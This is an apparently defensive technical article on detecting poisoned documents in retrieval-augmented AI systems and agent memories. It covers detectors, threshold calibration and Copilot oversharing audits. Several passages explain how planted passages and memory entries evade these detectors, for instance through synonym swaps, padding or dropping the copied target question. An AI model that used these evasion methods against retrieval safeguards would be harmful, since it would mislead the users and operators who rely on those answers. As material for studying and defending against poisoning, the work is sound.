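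Sampling probably contributed too. The COVID-19 papers made up a third of the corpus but had only 50 of its 10,200 questions, so about 25 sentinels covered nearly 34,000 documents. Sensitive subjects in a company's corpus may well also have many documents and few logged questions. That is a good reason to write extra queries for them, as QPD requires, but the topic gate result suggests that genuine documents on those subjects will also score high.

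### Using retrieved documents as queries

BiRD, published in May 2026, needs no list of sensitive subjects because it starts from the user's question. It retrieves the top 20 documents, then uses each one as a query and retrieves the top 20 for it. If an attacker has planted several similar texts for one question, they lie close to the question and to each other, so searching with one of them returns much the same list as the question did, in much the same order. A genuine document usually has other neighbours, so its list differs.

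Gao and colleagues compare the two lists with Spearman's rank correlation over the documents they share. If the lists have n documents in common, and δ is the difference between a document's positions among those n in each list, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ δ² / (n(n² − 1))

This is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and BiRD sets it to 0 if the lists share fewer than two documents. The document's score is

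S = similarity to the question / (1 − ρ)

Before documents reach the language model, BiRD removes any that score above 2.5. A document with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.8 if ρ is 0 and 8 if ρ is 0.9. BiRD removes it if ρ exceeds 0.68.

The researchers tested BiRD against PoisonedRAG with five planted documents per question, on three sets of questions, three retrievers and three language models. The attack succeeded on 75% to 95% of questions without a defence and on 6% to 51% with BiRD. BiRD did best on Natural Questions with the Mistral-7B model, where attack success fell from 93% to 6% and the share of correct answers rose from 16% to 71%. The abstract gives the largest reduction in attack success as 54%, which is inconsistent with this result. The extra searches added 0.9 seconds per question on average.

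BiRD also removes useful documents. With no attack under way, it lowered accuracy in 26 of the 27 combinations, by 11 percentage points on average and 22 at worst. Genuine documents can resemble each other too, for example when several pages repeat the same facts. The formula also handles short overlaps badly. If two lists share only two documents, in the same order, ρ is 1 and the score is infinite, even though two documents are very weak evidence.

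BiRD did almost nothing against prompt injection, in which the planted text contains instructions for the model. It changed the attack success rate by −4 to +7 percentage points. On one question set, the attack succeeded 26% of the time without a defence for all three retrievers, and 22% to 27% of the time with BiRD. Gao and colleagues nonetheless present the results on this set as evidence that a threshold chosen on PoisonedRAG carries over to prompt injection, because the attack succeeded less often against BiRD than against three rival defences.

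The signal depends partly on several planted documents resembling each other. An attacker could vary them more, but this would make them somewhat less similar to the question. BiRD also acts only when somebody asks the targeted question, so it can protect that user but cannot identify documents for an operator to delete in advance.

### Comparing new memories with past queries

AI agents often store notes from past conversations and retrieve them later, so a planted note can affect many sessions. MEMSAD, also from May 2026, checks each note before the agent stores it. It embeds the candidate entry c and compares it with a history H of recent queries:

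s(c) = ½ × (highest similarity to any query in H) + ½ × (average similarity to the queries in H)

The first term helps detect an entry written for one question, and the second helps detect an entry that resembles many questions. Gowda computes the same score for a sample of harmless entries and flags c if its score is more than two standard deviations above the sample's mean. Unlike QPD, MEMSAD doesn't check whether an entry reaches the top-k, so it doesn't account for competition from other entries.

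In a version that uses only the highest similarity, the detector and the retriever measure the same thing. Gowda proves that any small, continuous change to an entry's embedding that lowers its detection score must also lower its similarity to the closest past query, and so hurt its ranking for that query. The result needs an extra assumption for the combined score. The guarantee also applies only if the history contains the question the attacker is targeting. QPD is similarly limited by having to guess that question, whereas MEMSAD relies on past users having asked it.

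Gowda tested MEMSAD against three published attacks on a memory of 1,000 synthetic entries. It caught 40% of the entries planted by MINJA and 20% of those planted by InjecMEM, with no false alarms in the main test. It caught none of AgentPoison's entries under ordinary calibration. AgentPoison activates when a query contains a secret trigger phrase. MEMSAD caught all of its entries once Gowda added queries with that phrase to the calibration, but a defender who knew the phrase could simply search for it.

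Swapping four or five words in each planted entry for synonyms let 80% to 100% of the entries escape MEMSAD without making them any harder to retrieve. Gowda attributes this to embedding models that treat synonyms as nearly identical. But according to Gowda's own bound, such a small change in the embedding changes the detection score by at most 0.02. The entries that escaped must therefore have started just above the threshold, and a wider margin would have helped. The size of the effect is also unclear, since another table in the paper shows MEMSAD still catching 80% of MINJA entries after the substitutions.

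Adding a test of spelling patterns, which synonyms do change, raised detection of the altered InjecMEM entries from 0% to 40%.

The choice of queries matters as much here as for QPD. When Gowda calibrated the detector with random queries, it flagged 95% of harmless entries. It flagged 97% with queries from an unrelated field and 37% with a half-matched set. Even with well-matched queries, it flagged 9% to 14% in this experiment, compared with zero in the main test. AUROC for MINJA stayed at 0.914 throughout, so the detector ranked entries equally well in every case and only the threshold was wrong.

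## Legitimate documents that only sensitive queries retrieve

In the earlier example of 120 queries, a genuine guide to recovering a locked account had the same record as a poisoned page, with six sensitive hits and no benign ones. The guide is meant only for people who are locked out, so only sensitive queries should retrieve it.

### What a high score is evidence for

In a corpus that covers a sensitive subject well, many clean documents score near 1, which Thornton treats as a sign of poisoning. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often poisoned documents exceed the threshold than clean documents on the same subject. Suppose 90% of poisoned pages and 45% of genuine pages about account security exceed it. A flag then doubles the odds that a page is poisoned. If the corpus has one poisoned page for every 200 genuine ones on the subject, the odds rise from 1:200 to 1:100,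 which is still too low to justify deleting flagged pages.

A high score is better evidence of specialisation than of poisoning. If several unrelated sensitive questions return a document and a varied set of benign questions doesn't, the document is probably about the sensitive subjects and little else. Even this inference depends on which queries the defender counts as sensitive. If they include questions about parental leave, the leave policy may well score 1.

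However, a reviewer needs evidence about a document's origin and accuracy before concluding that it is malicious, and needs to know who is supposed to have access before concluding that it is confidential.

### Four kinds of flagged document

| Kind | Example | Evidence that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | A recovery page that tells administrators to turn off the login check | Unknown uploader or unexplained edit, and advice that contradicts the official procedure |
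| Confidential | A spreadsheet of staff salaries | Accurate and from the expected department, but only a few people should see it |
| Hazardous but legitimate | A security tester's report on getting past the login page | Known author, accurate and written for a good reason, but useful to an intruder |
| Merely specialised | The account-recovery guide | Known author, agrees with the official procedure and suits any reader |

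Sensitive documents include confidential ones, which do harm when the wrong person retrieves them, and hazardous ones, which do harm when somebody uses them for the wrong purpose. The tester's report is probably both confidential and hazardous.

A document's origin is usually the quickest thing to check. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) proposes attaching a signed record to every document when it enters the corpus, with its source, the date and a hash (a short code computed from the text, which changes if the text does). In a test with 500 Wikipedia passages, 63 attack documents and 200 queries, checking these records stopped every attack by outsiders without a valid signature. Attacks by insiders who had one succeeded 8% of the time with or without the check, so a document from a trusted uploader can still be poisoned. Legitimate documents may also lack a signature, because, as Patil acknowledges,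 the infrastructure for signing most government documents doesn't exist yet.

A document's edit history matters as much as its origin. When Patil replaced 20 existing passages with copies that had one number changed, the attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against the full defence, because its content checks cover only new documents. Comparing a document's current hash with the one from its last review would reveal such an edit, and the version history might show who made it.

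The reviewer should then read the text as the retriever receives it, since an attacker can hide text from human readers with invisible characters or formatting. Patil's system strips out hidden content and measures how much of the document disappears. It flags documents that lose more than 5% and blocks those that lose more than 20%. A hurried reviewer might also miss visible instructions that come late in a document. Thornton's example of a trigger document gives sound advice about multi-factor authentication in its first half, then tells administrators to disable security checks. Personal details don't prove that a file is genuine, because attackers can put personal information in poisoned documents, as Xian and colleagues note.

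A reviewer checking whether a document agrees with others has to compare their claims. Patil's automated version flags a new document as a possible contradiction if its embedding similarity to an authoritative document is between 0.55 and 0.92. That range mostly identifies documents on the same subject, and a genuine recovery guide could easily fall within it. The edited passages in the test had an average similarity of 0.996 to the originals. An edit that small can change a passage's similarity to any third document by at most about 0.085, so the check would usually treat the true and false versions alike. Patil reports no false positives, but the clean passages seem to have belonged to the baseline that the content checks skip, so the result is weak evidence about genuine new documents.

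Agreement with other documents is also misleading if those documents are poisoned. Attacks in Patil's test succeeded 5.7% of the time when 5% of the baseline was already poisoned, and 12.9% of the time when 10% was. It is safer to compare the document with an original outside the corpus, such as the IT department's master copy.

The reviewer compares who can open each confidential document with who needs it, which helps identify the documents that need action. If only the payroll team can retrieve the salary file, nothing is wrong, even if the file's QPD is 1.

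### Over-shared files and workplace assistants

A defender can also look for confidential files by running sensitive queries under an ordinary user's permissions and listing the documents retrieved. Any document on the list that this user shouldn't be able to read is a finding, even if it is genuine.

Workplace assistants have made such checks more urgent. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's files and messages. It is meant to retrieve only what the user has permission to open, but many of those permissions are too broad, and Microsoft lists oversharing among the most common risks of deploying Copilot. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, writes that when Copilot was announced, organisations were relying on obscurity rather than planned protection. For example, an employee could have had access to the salary file for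 years without knowing it existed.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) led a government trial of Copilot in 2024. DTA's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI* describes staff gaining access to documents they should not have had permission to open. The agency attributed this largely to organisations that hadn't checked the security and storage of their data before adopting Copilot, but gave no count of the incidents. In a smaller example, the IT consultancy iFeelTech logged in as an ordinary sales employee and asked Copilot to summarise recent compensation documents. Copilot did so and linked to the source file, using access that nobody had reviewed in three years.

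It is hard to tell how common such exposures are, because much of the evidence comes from companies that sell remedies. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) quotes Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, as saying he has seen "many cases" of agents revealing information to the wrong employees. Syskit, which sells governance software, surveyed 327 IT and security managers at US and UK organisations. Only 43% had thoroughly reviewed permissions before deploying AI tools, and 39% had confirmed a security incident linked to misconfiguration or excessive access in the past two years (Poireault, 2026, *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*). The incidents didn't have to involve AI, so the 39% figure doesn't measure leaks through AI assistants.

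In the same survey, 83% of managers said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data, but only 4% could produce a complete access report for an auditor within an hour, which is a reason to test access instead of asking about it. Confidentiality labels can fail too. In February 2026, according to John, Microsoft acknowledged that a code error had let Copilot summarise emails with confidential labels despite rules meant to prevent it. The emails were in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, so this error didn't expose one employee's mail to another.

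### Searching as an ordinary employee

Microsoft demonstrates this kind of audit in a video for small businesses. The administrator creates an account with no department, lists the files that most staff shouldn't find, and searches for them. Searches such as "customer address" and "company acquisition" bring up files that should be restricted. One of the sites holding these files is private, but its members include a group of everyone who reports directly or indirectly to the chief executive, which is the whole company. The presenter corrects the permissions and repeats the searches from a second new account, which no longer finds the sensitive files. The example is staged, so it doesn't measure how many exposed files the method would miss.

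Searches from a new account will miss some files that real employees can find. In Microsoft 365, a file shared through a company-wide link appears in a person's search results only after that person has opened the link, and a new account hasn't opened any. The account also belongs to no team, so if the whole marketing department has access to a finance folder, its searches won't show that. A fuller audit would repeat the queries with the permissions of several real roles.

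To find confidential files, the defender should search for information that would do damage if the wrong person learned it, such as a colleague's salary. This differs from searching for poison, where the queries are chosen because a false answer would do damage. Searching for the word "confidential" is a useful start, but it may miss files whose authors never labelled them.

No published test appears to apply QPD to this task, and Thornton's tests used only planted attack documents. There is also a good reason not to rank the results by QPD. Suppose an operator runs 20 sensitive and 100 benign queries as an ordinary employee, and the results include these three documents:

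| Document | Sensitive queries | Benign queries | QPD | May this employee read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary file | 8 (40%) | 40 (40%) | 0.50 | No |
| Published pay scales | 4 (20%) | 0 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Draft redundancy plan | 1 (5%) | 0 | 1.00 | No |

The salary file also lists job titles, teams and start dates, so many ordinary questions retrieve it and it has the lowest QPD. Yet it is the easiest of the three to find. Those ordinary questions make the exposure worse, because employees could come across salaries while asking about something else. Similarly, in the comedy sketch behind John's article, an employee asks Copilot for help with her quarterly goals and learns that her job is about to end.

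Ranking documents by how often the sensitive queries retrieve them works better here because it puts the salary file first. This doesn't require a benign query set, although running ordinary queries too could uncover files that the sensitive ones miss. However, retrieval frequency only measures how easy a document is to find. The redundancy plan ranks last but might do the most harm, so reviewers should check the whole list and use frequency only to decide where to start.

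The audit should also use a larger k than the live system, because an employee with permission to open a salary file ranked 30th may reach it with a more specific question. A poisoned document outside the top-k, by contrast, has no effect on the answer.

Permissions help less when every user draws on the same records, as the users of a medical assistant might. For such systems, Arzanipour and colleagues describe adding random noise to the relevance scores, so that an outsider can't reliably tell from an answer whether a particular document is in the corpus. The noise would also make retrieval less accurate. In their example, its standard deviation is about 1.4/ε, where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Even at ε = 10 that is 0.14, enough to push many relevant documents out of the top-k when the similarities are close together.

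### After a flag

When a detector flags a document, the operator has to decide whether to leave it in the results during the review, before knowing if it is poisoned or legitimate. Quarantine, which removes the document from the index but keeps a copy, is the cautious choice against poison, but it also keeps legitimate documents from people who need them.

If one flagged document in 20 is poisoned, quarantining all 20 during review is worthwhile only if leaving the poisoned document available would do more than 19 times as much harm as withholding a genuine one. That may well be true of pages with a supplier's bank details. It is less likely to be true of instructions for handling a gas leak, which somebody may need within minutes. For documents like these, a quick review is better than automatic quarantine.

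Hiding genuine security guidance can help an attacker. If the operator hides the real account-recovery guide but misses the poisoned page, the poisoned page has less competition for a place in the top-k results, and fewer sound documents contradict it. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, adding texts with the correct answer made poisoning much less successful, so removing such texts would probably make it more successful.

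As an intermediate option, Patil's system can keep using a doubtful document but mark it as less trustworthy. The system also multiplies each document's similarity by a trust weight, such as 0.8 for official agency publications and 0.1 for unsigned older material. An unsigned safety sheet with a similarity of 0.9 would score 0.09 and rank below an official page with a similarity of 0.2, which would score 0.16. Weights this low effectively hide the document. For medical and legal questions, the system sets a minimum trust of 0.8, which would exclude the sheet.

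Once the reviewer has identified the document, the operator can choose a permanent remedy. If the document was planted, the operator should delete it from the corpus, keep a copy as evidence, and check what else the same account uploaded. The operator should then scan again, because the deletion lets other documents into the top-k. If somebody altered a genuine page, restoring the earlier version is better than deleting the page.

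A confidential document should stay in the corpus with tighter permissions. Microsoft recommends hiding content from search only as a short-term measure, because people with permission can still open it and Copilot can't use it even for those who need it for their jobs. The hiding is also incomplete, since Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* says a hidden site can still appear in search and Copilot for a user who has recently interacted with it. A related control limits searches to a list of approved sites, but according to Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search*, it doesn't affect searches within a single site, so neither control would reliably stop an employee who had already found the salary file.

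Who should have access to a hazardous document depends on who needs it. The security team can keep a security tester's report to itself, but a warning about cleaning products that give off toxic gas when mixed has to reach everyone who cleans, even though somebody could misuse it.

A document that is specialised but not sensitive, such as the account-recovery guide, needs no restriction. The operator should return it to the index if it was removed, and record the decision with the document's hash so that later scans send it back to reviewers only if it has changed.

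## Setting and testing the flagging threshold

QPD ranks documents by suspicion, and the threshold determines how many of them reviewers have to read. Thornton proposes a false-positive rate of 0.01% for live use but gives no procedure for finding the threshold that produces it. Operators can choose among several standard rules, which differ mainly in what operators have to know beforehand.

| Rule | What the operator needs | What stays unknown |
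|---|---|---|
| Fixed score, such as 0.2 | Nothing | Misses and false alarms on this corpus |
| Quantile of clean documents' scores | A sample of clean documents | Misses |
| Alert budget | A limit on how many documents reviewers can read | Misses, and whether any flag is justified |
| Best F1 | Labelled poisoned and clean documents | Results on other attacks, or with a different share of poison |
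| False discovery control | A large sample of clean documents like those in the corpus | Misses |
| Cost-based cut, 1/(1 + r) | A calibrated probability that each document is poisoned, and r, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm | Whether the probabilities hold for new attacks |

### Fixed scores, quantiles, budgets and best F1

A fixed score is easy to copy from another system, but its effect varies widely between corpora. TrustRAG, a published filter, looks for retrieved passages that closely resemble each other and applies the same cut-offs to every corpus. When Kumar and Sahaym ran its first stage on four corpora, it removed 1.4% of the clean passages retrieved from medical abstracts, about 15% from legal and general text, and 66.5% from financial text.

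A bad cut-off does less damage if the system lowers a document's rank instead of removing it. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, built a system that classifies network traffic by retrieving records of past traffic. It penalises a record according to how far its similarity to the query falls below 0.40, and this worked better than removing records.

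Setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of clean scores should flag 1% of clean documents. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, a perplexity filter set this way flagged 0.3%, and a detector of unusual embeddings flagged 10.3%. Small samples are one reason for such gaps. The perplexity threshold came from at most 200 documents, so it was the second-highest score. Even with a random sample of 200, the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.8%.

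An alert budget, as used in the tests of Cisco's hub detector, fixes the reviewers' workload instead of the error rate. Reviewers might read the 20 highest-scoring documents after each scan, whether the corpus contains 0 or 100 planted documents. This is practical for a small team, but if 200 documents tie for first place under QPD, its scores can't be used to choose which 20 to read.

Choosing the threshold with the best F1 requires labelled attacks, and the best threshold depends on the share of poisoned documents. Suppose a loose threshold gives 90% recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, and a strict one gives 50% recall at 0.01%. In a test set of 1,000 poisoned and 10,000 clean documents, the loose threshold has the better F1, 0.90 against 0.67. In a corpus of 67,941 documents, 20 of them poisoned, the strict threshold has the better F1, 0.54 against 0.05. A researcher who tunes a detector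 on a test set with a high share of poisoned documents will therefore tend to recommend a threshold that is much too loose for a real corpus.

### Rare poison and low precision

This example uses a corpus the size of Thornton's security forum. At 90% recall, the detector finds 18 of the 20 poisoned documents, and the false-positive rate determines how many clean documents reviewers also have to read.

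| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 679 | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 68 | 21% |
| 0.01% | 7 | 73% |
| 0.001% | 0.7 | 96% |

Finding all 20 poisoned documents at a false-positive rate of 1% would raise precision only from 2.6% to 2.9%, so better recall would hardly help. Axelsson (1999) likewise argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms are the limiting factor for software that monitors computers for break-ins. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the false-alarm rate an operator needs may be too low to attain.

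Poisoned documents are often rarer than the attacks in security test sets. In the network data that Apurba and colleagues used, 2.5% of the records were attacks. In the example corpus, one document in 3,400 is poisoned. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have 70% precision on the network data and 2.6% on the example corpus.

The table also overstates QPD's performance, because recall usually falls as the threshold rises. With the 16.7% recall that Thornton reported for the forum at 0.01%, a scan would find about three of the 20 poisoned documents and raise seven false alarms, so its precision would be 33%. Even with 90% recall, precision at 0.01% would be only 40% if the attacker had planted five documents.

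### Confirming a false-positive rate of 0.01%

It takes a large test to show that a detector's false-positive rate is really this low. If the true rate is f, the chance that the detector flags none of n clean documents is (1 − f)^n. To rule out a rate of f or higher with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

| Rate to confirm | Clean documents needed if the detector flags none | If it flags one |
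|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,400 |

An operator needs this test and its 30,000 documents only to make predictions, such as how often the detector will flag new uploads or documents in somebody else's corpus. For a completed scan, the operator can just count the flags. If seven of 67,941 documents exceed the threshold, that scan's false-positive rate is at most about 0.01%, even if all seven flags are wrong.

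The test documents must be different from those the operator used to set the threshold. They should also be reasonably independent, since 30,000 pages generated from one template are much weaker evidence than 30,000 unrelated pages. The operator also has to know that the documents are clean. Nobody will read that many, so the operator might use a copy of the corpus from before outsiders could add to it. The operator could also use documents from a trusted publisher, but these may not resemble the rest of the corpus.

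Undetected poison in the sample used to set the threshold would be especially harmful. To flag 0.01% of documents, the operator would set the threshold so that three of the sample's 30,000 documents exceed it. If the sample contained ten poisoned documents that scored higher than every clean one, the threshold would fall among the poisoned documents' scores, and the detector would miss seven of the ten.

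For QPD, a sample of mostly unscored documents would pass the test easily but reveal little about the score. If the queries returned 1,200 documents, as in the earlier example, seven false alarms would be 0.01% of the corpus but 0.6% of the scored documents. An evaluation should report both figures.

### Ties at the top of the scale

Even with perfect information about clean documents, QPD may have no threshold that gives a false-positive rate of 0.01%. In the earlier example, up to 200 documents could tie at exactly 1. Suppose 18 poisoned documents and 100 clean ones do. Any threshold must then flag either all 118, for a false-positive rate of 0.15% and a precision of 15%, or none of them.

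Evaluation software can hide this problem. When it plots recall against the false-positive rate, it usually joins neighbouring points with a straight line. Someone could read a recall of 6% off that line at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. To achieve that recall, the operator would have to pick eight of the 118 tied documents at random, which would find one poisoned document on average.

Adding sensitive queries can create more ties, since each one can add up to ten documents with one sensitive hit and no benign hits. Adding benign queries tends to break ties, but only if they are close enough in subject to retrieve the tied documents. The minimum hit count described earlier also helps. Requiring three sensitive hits reduces the largest possible tie from 200 documents to 66, which is still far more than seven. Smoothing separates the remaining documents by ranking those with more sensitive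 hits higher. The operator should choose the fix before seeing which documents are poisoned, or the choice becomes another way of fitting the detector to the test.

### Controlling false discoveries

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, introduced earlier, needs a p-value for each document. Comparing the document with n documents known to be clean gives a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of clean documents that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

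To keep the expected share of false flags below α when testing m documents, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most αk/m, then flags the k documents with the lowest p-values. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that these p-values are not independent, because they all come from the same clean sample, but that existing procedures can still be used with this kind of dependence.

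Unlike Fisher's test, this method doesn't assume that queries are independent, but it needs many clean documents that are representative of the clean part of the corpus. Because no p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1), the procedure must flag at least m/((n + 1)α) documents if it flags any, according to Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*. With m = 67,941 documents to test, n = 5,000 clean documents for comparison and α = 10%, the minimum is 136. If only 20 documents are poisoned, the procedure will almost certainly flag nothing, even if all 20 score higher than every clean document. Flagging as few as 20 would require about 34,000 clean documents.

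The guarantee is also an average over many possible clean samples, but an operator has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) reports simulations in which ordinary conformal p-values controlled the false discovery rate for a given clean sample only if that sample was very large. A stricter version controlled it for at least 90% of samples.

Ties in QPD can also prevent the procedure from flagging any documents. Suppose the operator tests only the 1,200 documents that the queries returned, and one in six of the clean documents used for comparison scores exactly 1. No p-value can then be lower than about 17%, which is too high to flag a document at an α of 10%.

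Deng and Fu show that the operator can break such ties by drawing each p-value at random from the range that the tie covers, without losing the guarantee. This can produce flags where the ordinary method produces none. But the draw treats tied poisoned and clean documents alike, and they conclude that randomization doesn't generally replace a larger clean sample. They also prove that giving higher-scoring documents the more favourable draws can break the guarantee. It is better to build the number of hits into the score and to score the clean sample in exactly the same way.

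### Weighing misses against false alarms

If a document has probability p of being poisoned, leaving it alone costs p × (cost of a miss) on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is the cheaper choice when

p > 1 / (1 + r)

where r is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. If the costs are equal, the cut is 50%. If a miss costs 19 times as much, the cut is 5%, which matches the earlier example of quarantining 20 documents to catch one poisoned one.

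The rule works only if p is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 5% of the documents with p = 5% are poisoned. QPD is not a calibrated probability, since a sound account-recovery guide can score 1. With r = 4, the rule's threshold is 0.2, the same as the example threshold in Thornton's repository. But a QPD above 0.2 only means that the document is retrieved more than a quarter as often for sensitive queries as for benign ones.

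To convert a document's QPD into the probability that it is poisoned, the operator would need to know how common poison is and how much more common that score is among poisoned documents than among clean ones. In the example corpus, the odds that a random document is poisoned are 1 to 3,396. For a score to indicate a 20% probability of poisoning, it would have to be about 850 times as common among poisoned documents as among clean ones. Estimating such a ratio takes many examples of realistic poison, which operators rarely have.

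Even a detector designed to produce probabilities can get them badly wrong. Kumar and Sahaym trained one on samples in which 34% of the documents were poisoned, then used it where the share ranged from 9% to 75%. In 12 of their 26 test conditions, replacing a threshold of 0.5 with a cost-based one changed no decisions. In two of these, the costs were equal, so the thresholds were identical, and in the other ten, no document scored between them. The choice mattered more where scores were spread out. On one set of legal contracts, the cost-based threshold reduced misses from 6.3% to 3.6% but raised the false-positive rate from 4.1% to 8.1%.

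An operator without probabilities can work backward from review results. If reviewers find that one in 50 of the documents just above the threshold is poisoned, the threshold is about right when a miss is 49 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is more harmful than that, the operator should lower the threshold.

### Ranking failure and threshold failure

A detector can fail in two ways when attackers change their methods. Suppose clean documents score between 0 and 0.3 and known poison scores 0.9, so the operator sets the threshold at 0.6. If a new kind of poison scores 0.5, the detector misses all of it, even though every poisoned document still ranks above every clean one and AUROC is still 1. This is a threshold failure, and the operator can fix it by lowering the threshold to 0.4. If the new poison instead scores between 0 and 0.3, like the clean documents, the ranking has failed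 and no threshold can separate the two.

In October 2026, Kumar and Sahaym produced both failures by removing two shortcuts that a detector could use to recognise the poison. The first was the target question, which PoisonedRAG copies into its passages. The second was length, because the poison they generated for a corpus of medical abstracts was much shorter than the abstracts. They padded it with shuffled words from clean documents. The results below are for a published filter that examines a document's text and a scorer that they trained themselves.

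| Detector and change to the poison | AUROC | Missed at the deployed threshold | Missed at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published filter, question removed | 0.953 → 0.758 | 19.1% → 76.3% | 21.6% → 79.6% |
| Trained scorer, poison padded | 1.000 → 0.953 | 0% → 98.6% | 0% → 32.1% |
| Trained scorer, poison padded and question removed | 1.000 → 0.483 | 0% → 100% | 0% → 95.7% |

The published filter ranked the altered poison poorly, missing nearly 80% of it even when the threshold allowed 5% false alarms. The trained scorer missed 98.6% of the padded poison, mostly because of where its threshold was set. A threshold allowing 5% false alarms would have cut its misses to 32.1%. Its AUROC of 0.953 gave little indication of the high miss rate. With both shortcuts removed, the trained scorer's ranking was no better than chance.

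The scorer had learned to associate short documents with poisoning, so padding the poisoned documents made them look safe. When Kumar and Sahaym retrained it without document length as an input, it missed only 2.6% of the padded poison. A different type of model with the same inputs as the original missed none. The 98.6% figure therefore shows how badly a threshold can fail, but it is not typical of detectors. The tests also used only 40 questions per corpus.

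Most published studies don't report enough to tell the two failures apart. Of the 21 evaluations in Kumar and Sahaym's survey, 12 gave no false-positive rate at the deployed threshold, and 20 gave no measure of ranking. In one of the 21, the poisoned texts had 119 to 162 words and every clean text had exactly 100, so a detector that only counted words would have had an AUROC of 0.999.

A threshold can also fail when the number of planted documents changes. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested a detector that uses statistics of the retrieved passages' similarity scores, with its threshold set to flag 1% of clean results. With one planted passage per question, it caught 59 of the 60 answers in which the attacker's claim appeared. With five, it caught none, probably because the planted passages then filled most or all of the five retrieved places and no longer stood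 out.

### Could the same shortcut inflate QPD?

Kumar and Sahaym did not test QPD, which ignores a document's text once the retriever has ranked it. But a copied question also affects the retriever's ranking. In one of their experiments, they pooled PoisonedRAG's five planted passages for each question with five clean ones and kept the five that ranked highest. On average, 4.79 of these were planted, so a given planted passage had a 96% chance of coming up for its own target question. After they deleted the copied question from the planted passages, the average fell to 2.40 and the chance to 48%.

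A planted passage that no query retrieves has no QPD, so a test with standard poison could overstate recall by a factor of two, even if the sensitive queries include the exact target questions. The overstatement could be greater if the defender has only similar questions, because standard poison copies the target question and so shares many words with paraphrases of it.

Copying a question into the poison could also lead a researcher to choose a bad threshold. Poison that contains the question may come up for five or six of its wordings in the sensitive set, and the researcher might conclude that requiring three sensitive hits would miss no poison. Poison without the copied question might come up for only one or two wordings and fall below that minimum. To check for both problems, a researcher could run the same queries against the same poison with and without the copied question and compare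 each document's hit counts.

Padding seems less likely to help an attacker against QPD, because padded poison still has to be retrieved. On the medical corpus, target questions retrieved 96% of the poison padded with shuffled words, but only 18% of the padded poison without the copied question.

### A filter that acts on nearly every query

A defence can reduce attacks substantially and still be a poor detector. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2027) describes CoordGuard, a filter that looks for groups of retrieved passages that resemble both each other and the query. Passages planted for the same question tend to form such a group, but so do genuine passages about one event or person. In its "always-filter" mode, CoordGuard removes the highest-scoring group whenever it finds one. A second mode removes the group only if its score is unusually high compared with scores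 from 500 clean queries.

| Mode | Attacked queries affected | Clean queries affected | Attack success | Correct answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | None | None | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| Always filter | 92% | 90% | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| Threshold set for 10% of clean queries | 51% | 10% | 32.5% | 30.8% |

The always-filter mode made attacks much less successful because it chose the right passages to remove. Removing the same number at random left attack success at 47%. But the always-filter mode acted on 90% of clean queries and 92% of poisoned ones, so its activation is almost no evidence of an attack. It also lowered accuracy on clean queries by more than 13 percentage points.

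With the threshold in place, the filter is about five times as likely to intervene on an attacked query as on a clean one. An intervention is therefore evidence of an attack, but weak evidence when attacks are rare. If one query in 1,000 were under attack, the filter would intervene on about 200 clean queries for every attacked one.

The threshold affected close to the intended share of clean queries: 5.4%, 9.6%, 20.6% and 30.8% at targets of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. It caught attacks less consistently. In the main test, the researchers added planted passages directly to a list of candidates. When a keyword search had to find the passages in the corpus instead, a threshold that affected 10% of clean queries affected only 28% of attacked ones.

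Li and colleagues advise operators to recalibrate after any change to the retriever, the filter's embedding model, the corpus or k, and to monitor how often the filter acts. A QPD threshold also depends on both query sets, so operators should recalibrate it after changing either one.

### What a credible evaluation reports

Kumar and Sahaym propose six reporting rules for filters that screen retrieved documents. Most of them suit QPD as well, although a scan of a whole corpus needs some additions. A credible evaluation would report:

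- How the researchers made the poison, including how many documents they planted, how often these contain the target question, and how their lengths compare with those of clean documents. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, the last two figures helped predict on which corpora detectors would look nearly perfect, but they pointed the wrong way for 40 of 90 individual combinations of corpus, attack and detector.
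- Both query sets in full, with a note of any sensitive query that repeats an attacker's target question.
- The rule that set the threshold and the documents behind it, which should be separate from the test documents.
- Raw counts at that threshold of poisoned documents found, missed and never returned by any query, and of false alarms, along with an upper confidence limit for the false-positive rate. Readers can then work out the precision for their own corpus.
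- The number of documents tied at the highest score. Kumar and Sahaym suggest giving the number of distinct scores, but this is not enough on its own. In one of their medical tests the scores took 397 different values, yet none fell between the two cuts they were comparing.
- Comparisons between detectors at the same false-positive rate. Kumar and Sahaym call a filter that misses nothing but blocks more than half of the clean documents "a closed door, not a detector".
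- Results for poison with the target question removed, for poison of a different length, and for different numbers of planted documents. For each change, the evaluation should state how much of the poison the target questions still retrieve and whether it still makes the false claim.

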